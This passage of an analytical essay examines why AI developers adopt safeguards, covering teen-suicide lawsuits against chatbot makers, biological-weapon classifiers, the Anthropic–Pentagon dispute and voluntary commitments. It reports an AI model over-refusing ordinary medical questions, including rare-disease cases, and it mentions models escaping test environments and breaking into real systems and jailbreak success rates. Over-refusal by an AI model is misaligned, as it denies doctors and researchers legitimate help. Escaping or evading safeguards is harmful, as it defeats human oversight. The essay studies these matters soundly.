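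In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms when they announced the settlement. A settlement helps the families who sign it, but no jury decides whether the company was at fault, so later victims have less to rely on in their own cases.

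Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports seven over psychological harm in 2025. A California court has since combined several cases into one proceeding, and lawyers told the court they would file more (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

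Publicity brought in officials who had more power than any single family. Several states began investigating Character.AI because of Garcia's lawsuit. Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, the day OpenAI announced age estimation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about those controls. Both attorneys general were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, so it had a strong reason to satisfy them.

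New laws then made some of the voluntary safeguards compulsory. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. It also requires operators to remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. American law had long given copyright owners a similar right to a minimum payment. Neither state barred minors from open-ended chats, so Character.AI's decision to do so remained voluntary.

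### How long the families had to wait

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors about 20 months after Sewell died and 13 months after Garcia sued. OpenAI began estimating users' ages about nine months after Adam died and five months after the Raines sued. The Raines may have had a shorter wait because Garcia had already drawn attention to the problem and shown that a case could survive in court. But OpenAI also had more money and had already started some of the work, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

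Both delays probably understate how long victims go without protection, because they start with a death that a family connected to a chatbot, and earlier victims may have died without anyone making the connection. The power also came from people who were not themselves in danger. Unlike a suicidal teenager whose parents can sue, an isolated adult may have nobody to act for them.

OpenAI's improved crisis responses apply to users of any age. But adults got the option to have ChatGPT alert a trusted person more than seven months after parents got similar alerts about teenagers. Jain complained that Character.AI had kept the features that foster emotional dependence, which also affect adults. A company has better reasons to let adults make their own choices than to let teenagers do so, so this difference in protection does not prove that it values adults less.

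The families' success against Character.AI may also be temporary. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, two days before a group of state attorneys general asked the court to consider safety and privacy in any sale. The attorneys general warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The threat of lawsuits also deters a company much less when it has few assets left, as Shavell's model predicts.

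Character.AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December along with users' private chats, including those from the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that by late November 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, which the company had promised never to sell. The only bidder Character.AI had disclosed was a business set up one day before the company selected it.

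## Safeguards against help with biological weapons

The strongest case for the harm account is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have spent heavily to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Unlike the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI, who knew whom they had lost and which chatbot to blame, the future victims of an engineered pandemic don't know who they are and have no lawyers, no association and nobody to sue.

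The harm could be enormous, but its probability is uncertain. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. If AI models raised the yearly chance of an attack that deadly by 1 in 10,000, the result would be an expected 1,500 additional deaths a year.

### How the safeguards work

Developers first test what a model can do by having experts question it and researchers compare how well people complete relevant tasks with and without its help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls for stricter protection when a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use biological weapons. Anthropic set this threshold in its frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities.

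The main safeguard for a model near the threshold is a pair of language models, one that filters what users ask and one that filters what the model answers. Anthropic trained these filters on artificial examples of forbidden requests, plainly harmless ones, and legitimate ones on related subjects, so that they would block the forbidden ones without blocking all of biology. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for their research.

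Slower, more thorough software checks conversations afterwards for misuse the filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find and report ways past the filters.

None of this would help if somebody stole the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief could run the model without filters. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls. Some require two people to approve access to the weights, and others limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take nearly 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

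### What triggered the stricter levels

All three companies first applied their stricter levels within ten weeks or so in 2025.

| Developer | First model | Date | What the developer had established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July | It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could |
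| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | The model had reached an early warning level set below the full threshold |

In February 2025, days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that without the right safeguards the model could help people create bioweapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the threshold and released it with ordinary protections. But it decided to have the stricter ones ready for its next leading model, whether or not tests proved they were necessary.

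In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44% of a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

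In mid-2025 the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work in practice. It had 153 novices attempt ordinary laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out that models helped. Newer models are also much more capable. Still, the trial suggests that the three companies acted before the danger from their models was clear, which is the opposite of what DuPont did with PFOA.

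Under its policy, Anthropic had to apply the stricter level to any model it could not show to be safely below the threshold, so the companies were not simply being generous. But Anthropic had written that rule itself, and the United States had no binding rules for such models, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical account from May 2025.

### What the filters cost

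Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype of the filters refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An improved version still raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper design. A simple check reads the model's internal activity as it writes, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive filter. In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests. It costs a fortieth as much as an intermediate design, which itself cost about 50% more than the original filters. If the original filters added 23.7% to computing costs, the new ones would add roughly

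23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

The filters Anthropic actually used cost more than that. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety checks had used as much as 16% of computing power in some recent launches, though those checks covered every kind of misuse.

A company might have accepted these costs when the filters stopped one request in 2,000, because a filter that narrow annoys few customers. It is less clear that this explanation holds for newer models. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave 6,845 ordinary medical and biological questions to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026. It refused 1,945, or 28%. On a set of rare disease cases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122, while its predecessor,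 Claude Opus 4.8, refused none.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish that the biological weapons filter caused these refusals. Anthropic had said that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, but this did not happen in the tests. Exam questions are also a poor sample of what people normally ask. If the filter was responsible, though, Anthropic was turning away doctors and researchers, who are valuable customers. It may also have done some harm, since a doctor who gets no answer may take longer to diagnose a sick child.

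Anthropic does not protect all its models equally. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether three of them would assess biological sequences, some hazardous and some harmless.

| Model | Hazardous sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic released under its lower safety level because it was less capable. The potential victims are the same for all three models, so Haiku's lack of refusals fits the harm account, under which a company applies weaker safeguards where it expects less danger. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is harder to justify, because Sonnet 5 refused 31 percentage points more of the harmless sequences but only 6 points more of the hazardous ones.

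### The pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a more expensive precaution and "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse filters, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He said the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

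In his statement, Amodei did not say which kinds of misuse the filters were failing to stop, so the pause may have had as much to do with hacking as with biology. The pause also came at a time of unusual pressure. During the summer, models from several companies had escaped test environments and in some cases broken into real systems. Voters had also just elected a Democratic House majority whose leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

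A pause on releases normally costs a company sales, which would make it good evidence that concern for harm or its leaders' beliefs mattered. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the precautions would prevent a more expensive disaster, or that the next model was very powerful. Either way, shareholders did not punish the company for waiting, even though it had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not.

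### Whether governments were the reason

Governments care a great deal about biological weapons, and they can regulate or block a product on behalf of victims who can't act for themselves. In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies promised the White House they would test their models for biological risks. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government.

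The timing in 2025 does not fit this explanation very well. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, the same month Meta cut back its work on misinformation. If American developers were responding only to Washington, they would probably have relaxed their biological safeguards too, but they introduced stricter ones within seven months. European pressure is a more plausible explanation, because EU rules requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks took effect on 2 August, the day after Google released Deep Think. But Anthropic had committed to stricter safeguards in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on its law.

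These safeguards are now somewhat less voluntary. Besides the European rules, a California law has required large developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Neither law specifically requires filters like Anthropic's. The Miami Herald reports that a federal order from June 2026 asks developers for voluntary access to their models but does not require them to get approval.

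Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to make tests for biological weapons risk mandatory. His position fits poorly with the theory, described by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, that firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation. But a company that already pays for safeguards also gains if the law makes its competitors pay for them. The rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed would cover its main rivals, since they would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

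Anthropic's choice of which weapons to filter first is better evidence of whether its safeguards follow power or harm. At first, its filters covered only biological weapons, even though governments also fear nuclear and chemical weapons. A nuclear weapon requires materials that are extremely hard to get, so advice from a chatbot adds less to the danger, and chemical weapons do not spread from person to person. A company that wanted mainly to please governments would have had little reason to delay filters for the other two. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a nuclear filter it had developed with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

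### Whether one disaster could ruin the company

A developer whose model helped cause a pandemic might well go bankrupt, so it has a selfish reason to prevent one. But as in Shavell's model, the developer can't lose more than its assets, which weakens that reason.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion spends $500 million a year on biological safeguards, and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm would be $100 trillion.

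| | Loss from a pandemic | Smallest reduction in yearly risk that justifies the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company's shareholders | $1 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Society | $100 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

If the safeguards reduced the risk by 1 in 20,000, a company that cared only about its shareholders would not buy them, but one that cared about the victims would. Nobody knows the real reduction, so we can't tell from developers' spending which kind of company they are. A company that cared only about its shareholders would have even less reason to buy safeguards if investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used.

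Amodei also argues that legal liability is not enough to ensure safety and that the country needs regulation too. Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks the incentives are misaligned.

### Founders, funders and staff

The values account fits this case well because some of the people in charge had stated their beliefs publicly. Amodei had worked on the risks of AI since 2016 (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. He had co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival and had invested early in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on preventing pandemics, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

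For biological weapons, this account is hard to separate from the harm account, because these people believed the harm could be enormous. If there were convincing proof that models do not help attackers, a company that followed harm would remove its filters, while one that followed its founders' convictions might keep them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the stricter protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but later models were more capable, so nobody has seen it make that choice.

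Staff can also put pressure on a developer by leaving or by choosing another employer. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took more interest in the practice once candidates told them this was their reason. These AI researchers are using their power as stakeholders on behalf of strangers, the future victims, whom Mitchell, Agle and Wood would call dependent stakeholders.

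A pandemic could kill executives, investors and legislators along with everybody else, so powerful people have a personal stake in this safeguard. They had no such stake in most of the other cases of diffuse harm. DuPont's executives, for example, could drink different water from the people near their plant.

### Developers that do less

Developers of similarly capable models have not taken similar precautions, so the size of the harm cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published safety report. xAI published a report in August that described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Its founder, Elon Musk, had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, so a founder's fears do not guarantee early action.

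DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. In early 2025 Amodei said a DeepSeek model had performed worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out dangerous biological information. Amodei runs a competitor, but an American government institute reached a similar conclusion about misuse in general. In its tests that September, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models.

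Feasibility explains part of this difference. The developer of an open-weight model can't force users to keep a filter or monitor what they do with their own copies. It can still leave dangerous material out of the training data and test the model before release, so feasibility doesn't excuse skipping such tests. OpenAI took both steps for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before releasing the larger one, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it and found that the copy remained below the company's threshold.

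Open-weight models also limit the filters' benefit. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try an unfiltered model that is some months behind, so Anthropic's safeguards may mostly delay attacks. If Anthropic wanted only to avoid blame, it would be content with this, since the attacker would be using someone else's product. Amodei wants other developers to adopt safeguards too, as someone who cared about the victims would, although a law requiring them would also help Anthropic commercially.

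### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI models can also be used to change people's political views. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers to measure before release, alongside weapons, hacking and models acting on their own. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk as medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework covered. The new framework covered dangers that could cause severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger also had to be plausible, measurable, substantially new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its products, instructing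 its models how to behave, and investigating influence operations.

These safeguards are real, but they mostly govern how people use a model after its release. OpenAI no longer promised to hold back a model because it was too persuasive. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in technology and journalism whose criticism *Fortune* also reported, thought the change ignored people who are especially easy to manipulate, such as children and people who know little about AI.

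Later experiments support the concern about persuasiveness. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a conversation with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, so the effect on an ordinary electorate would probably be much smaller. But a small effect can matter, since about 43,000 votes in three states decided the 2020 American presidential election.

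OpenAI's priorities are consistent with the harm account if harm is measured mainly in deaths, because few plausible propaganda campaigns would kill as many people as an engineered pandemic. Safeguards are also more feasible for biology, where a filter can look for a fairly narrow set of dangerous topics. Political manipulation is harder to filter because it draws on the same skill as writing a charity appeal or a sales pitch. That is a good reason not to block persuasion in general, but it doesn't justify ceasing to measure it.

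The requirement that a danger be sudden or irreversible is especially likely to exclude diffuse harms, because they usually build up slowly. OpenAI may have had sound reasons for choosing it, but it leaves out much the same harms that, according to Shapira and Zingales, reputation fails to deter. Victims of political manipulation are also poorly placed to object to the change, because voters misled by a chatbot, like the people who drank DuPont's PFOA, usually don't know that anything has happened to them.

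## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

The American government had little reason to object to Anthropic's filters for biological weapons, but in early 2026 it demanded that the company drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Few stakeholders have more power than a government, which can be a company's customer, regulator and prosecutor at once. If safeguards simply follow power, one would expect Anthropic to have agreed.

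### The limits and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

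In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought today's models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though the country might need such weapons one day, and he offered to help with the research. On surveillance, he objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would weaken his case against autonomous weapons but strengthen his case against surveillance.

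Both limits existed only as written terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither see what the Department asked Claude to do nor block a forbidden use. It had to trust the Department to follow the limits, so they offered weaker protection than a filter would.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the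 limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February, and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
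| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
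| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind this rhetoric is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could forbid some lawful missions, the armed forces would have to fight under many different companies' rules. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier forbade the use of its software to defend an ally.

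The Department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the military could phone in real time to request an exception, which might be useless during an attack. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department before the deadline that the company did not object to the operation.

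Amodei accepted much of the democratic argument. He said that the military makes military decisions, that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help it switch. On surveillance, he replied that the law had not caught up with AI. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but a private contract is a poor substitute for a law because the company can drop the limit at any time. The Department therefore has a strong case for buying from another supplier but a much weaker one for punishing Anthropic, since it could have protected its authority over operations by ending the contract.

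### Two courts, two answers

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model the military was already using. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

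The appeals court in Washington reviewed the exclusion under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly and does not require a hostile motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, so it could still introduce restrictions the military did not want. It also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the president and defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks." ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

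The courts' disagreement about the motive matters for other developers. If Lin is right, a company that quietly kept the same limits might have lost only its contract. If the appeals court is right, refusing the term was enough to justify the exclusion, and any supplier that keeps such a limit risks being excluded too.

Both rulings were in force in late November. The full appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Meanwhile, the Department was replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

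### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

All four developers, including Anthropic, had close relationships with the Pentagon, according to records that The Intercept sued to obtain (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle, 2026). The other three accepted some version of the wording that Anthropic refused.

| Developer | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | After staff or public reaction |
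|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No directing of autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control; a vaguer limit on monitoring Americans | Added a clearer ban on domestic surveillance within days |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", according to The Information | States that the AI is not intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto | Signed despite a letter from more than 600 employees |
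| xAI | All lawful uses, according to Axios | None made public | No known change |

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said it included the same two principles Anthropic had defended, but the weapons clause mostly restated rules that already bound the Department and that it could change. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the message's tone. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying it would run the models on its own cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared staff involved. If those controls work, they could protect people better than a promise Anthropic could not check.

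Many people quickly deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. By 3 March OpenAI had added to its deal that its AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This included surveillance with data bought from companies, which had been Amodei's main example. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." The power account explains this change well, because the danger of surveillance was the same as it had been on 27 February.

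Google's employees had less influence than they once did. In 2018 about 4,000 of them protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and the letter in 2026 did not stop the new agreement.

### Whom the limits protect

The limit on surveillance protects more than 300 million Americans, few of whom would learn that an AI model had searched their records. The limit on weapons protects soldiers and civilians whom a machine might mistake for a target, many of them in other countries. These people had not organised to demand anything from Anthropic. If the company had quietly dropped both limits, they would probably never have known, because much of the work is classified.

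Legal exposure hardly explains the refusal either, since the Department was asking only for lawful uses. Feasibility doesn't explain it, because leaving two sentences in a contract is no harder than deleting them. The remaining explanations are harm and values. Anthropic had kept both limits in its terms for about two years, so its beliefs were on record well before the dispute. It also knew that acting on them would likely bring retaliation, since an official had already threatened to "make sure they pay a price," as Scientific American reported.

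Still, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions under pressure from the Department, as the power account predicts. Its surveillance limit also covers only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful intelligence work abroad. Surveillance can harm foreigners too, and they have even less influence over an American company. Amodei's main concern was that a government might use AI against its own citizens and so undermine democracy. This concern fits the values account better than an account based on the number of people harmed.

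### Whether refusing paid

A defender of the power account can reply that the government was not Anthropic's only powerful stakeholder. Some researchers who had joined because of its safety practices might have left if it had given in, and customers might have admired the refusal. Such departures are plausible, since Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

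Whether the refusal was good business depends on which losses Anthropic expected. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year.

| Expected loss | Amount per year | New subscribers needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement alone | Up to $100 million | About 417,000 |
| Wider losses from the government's penalties, if they came to $2 billion | $2 billion | About 8.3 million |

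New subscribers could plausibly have made up for the revenue lost with the agreement, but the wider losses would have been much harder to replace. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though it had a reason to estimate high because it was suing the government. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with a federal agency.

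The actual damage seems to have been smaller. Government lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for unrelated work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between mid-February and early April, to over $30 billion. The government cited later reports of growth as evidence that the company had suffered no stigma, but Lin gave them little weight because the injunction had blocked the penalties by then. Much of the growth came from businesses buying coding tools, so the growth does not show that the refusal attracted those customers.

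Anthropic also had some power over the government. Claude was the first leading AI model on the military's classified networks, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities." In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that could help defend computer systems. Anthropic's executives may have guessed that the government needed Claude too much to carry out its threats for long.

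### When every influence counts as power

These replies are plausible, but they expose a weakness in the power account. If Anthropic had given in, defenders of the account would have attributed the decision to the government's power. Because Anthropic refused, they can attribute it to the power of employees, customers or the public. If the account can explain any decision after the fact, the decision is not evidence for it. The values account can fail in the same way.

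To test the power account, a researcher has to estimate in advance how much each group could harm the company. The account predicts that Anthropic would keep the limits only if it expected angry employees and customers to harm it more for dropping them than the government would for keeping them. On 26 February the government's threats were specific and enormous, but there is no public record of Anthropic's employees threatening to resign or of large customers threatening to leave. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, while OpenAI had far more consumers who could delete its app in protest, yet OpenAI signed. On this evidence, the power account wrongly predicted that Anthropic would drop the limits.

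The jump in downloads is not enough to save the power account, because a benefit explains a decision only if the people who made it expected the benefit. Internal forecasts from before the deadline would be much better evidence. They would count strongly against the power account if they showed that executives expected refusal to cost more than it brought in, even after counting the resignations and lost customers that compliance would cause, and in its favour if they predicted a wave of resignations over compliance or a profitable surge of support for refusal.

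A future negotiation could provide another test if the exclusion lasts, the public loses interest and employees stop asking about the limits. If Anthropic still turned down a profitable contract to keep the limits, stakeholder power would be a poor explanation. If it accepted "all lawful uses", although its models were no more reliable and the surveillance laws had not changed, its refusal in February would look much more like a response to attention from the public and employees.

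## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use while the government was trying to make it drop them. Most of AI companies' safety promises are easier to keep, or to forget, because nobody is responsible for checking them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety and security of their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

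### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the other 117 in discussion with their co-authors. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying which harms they meant.

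The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the group's high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

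A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have done the work without disclosing it, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child exploitation impossible to detect.

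### Which promises companies kept best

The scores below come from the study. The other columns are a rough classification.

| Commitment | Average score | Who mainly benefits | Who can check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | People whom fakes would deceive or depict | Anyone with the right software | Low, with a shared standard |
| Report what models can do and their risks | 64% | Customers and the public | Anyone | Low for good news, higher for bad |
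| Research risks to society | 55% | The public | Hardly anyone, because the wording is vague | As much as the company chooses |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | Governments and other developers | Those who receive it | Low to join a forum, higher to admit failures |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | The public | Outsiders, if the company publishes the results | Staff time and possible delays |
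| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | The public | Hardly anyone, because the wording is vague | As much as the company chooses |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Users and the public | Anyone | Fairly low |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | The company and possible victims of misuse | Almost nobody outside | High |

The last commitment has two averages because the study is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets either no points for it or full marks.

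Companies scored worst on preventing theft of their model weights, even though a theft would make their filters useless. The low score probably reflects secrecy more than neglect, because developers have a selfish reason to protect weights, which are among their most valuable property, and publishing the details could help a thief. The score is therefore weaker evidence against the view that safeguards follow the size of the harm than it first appears. However, the people a stolen model might hurt cannot tell whether a company is being secretive or neglectful.

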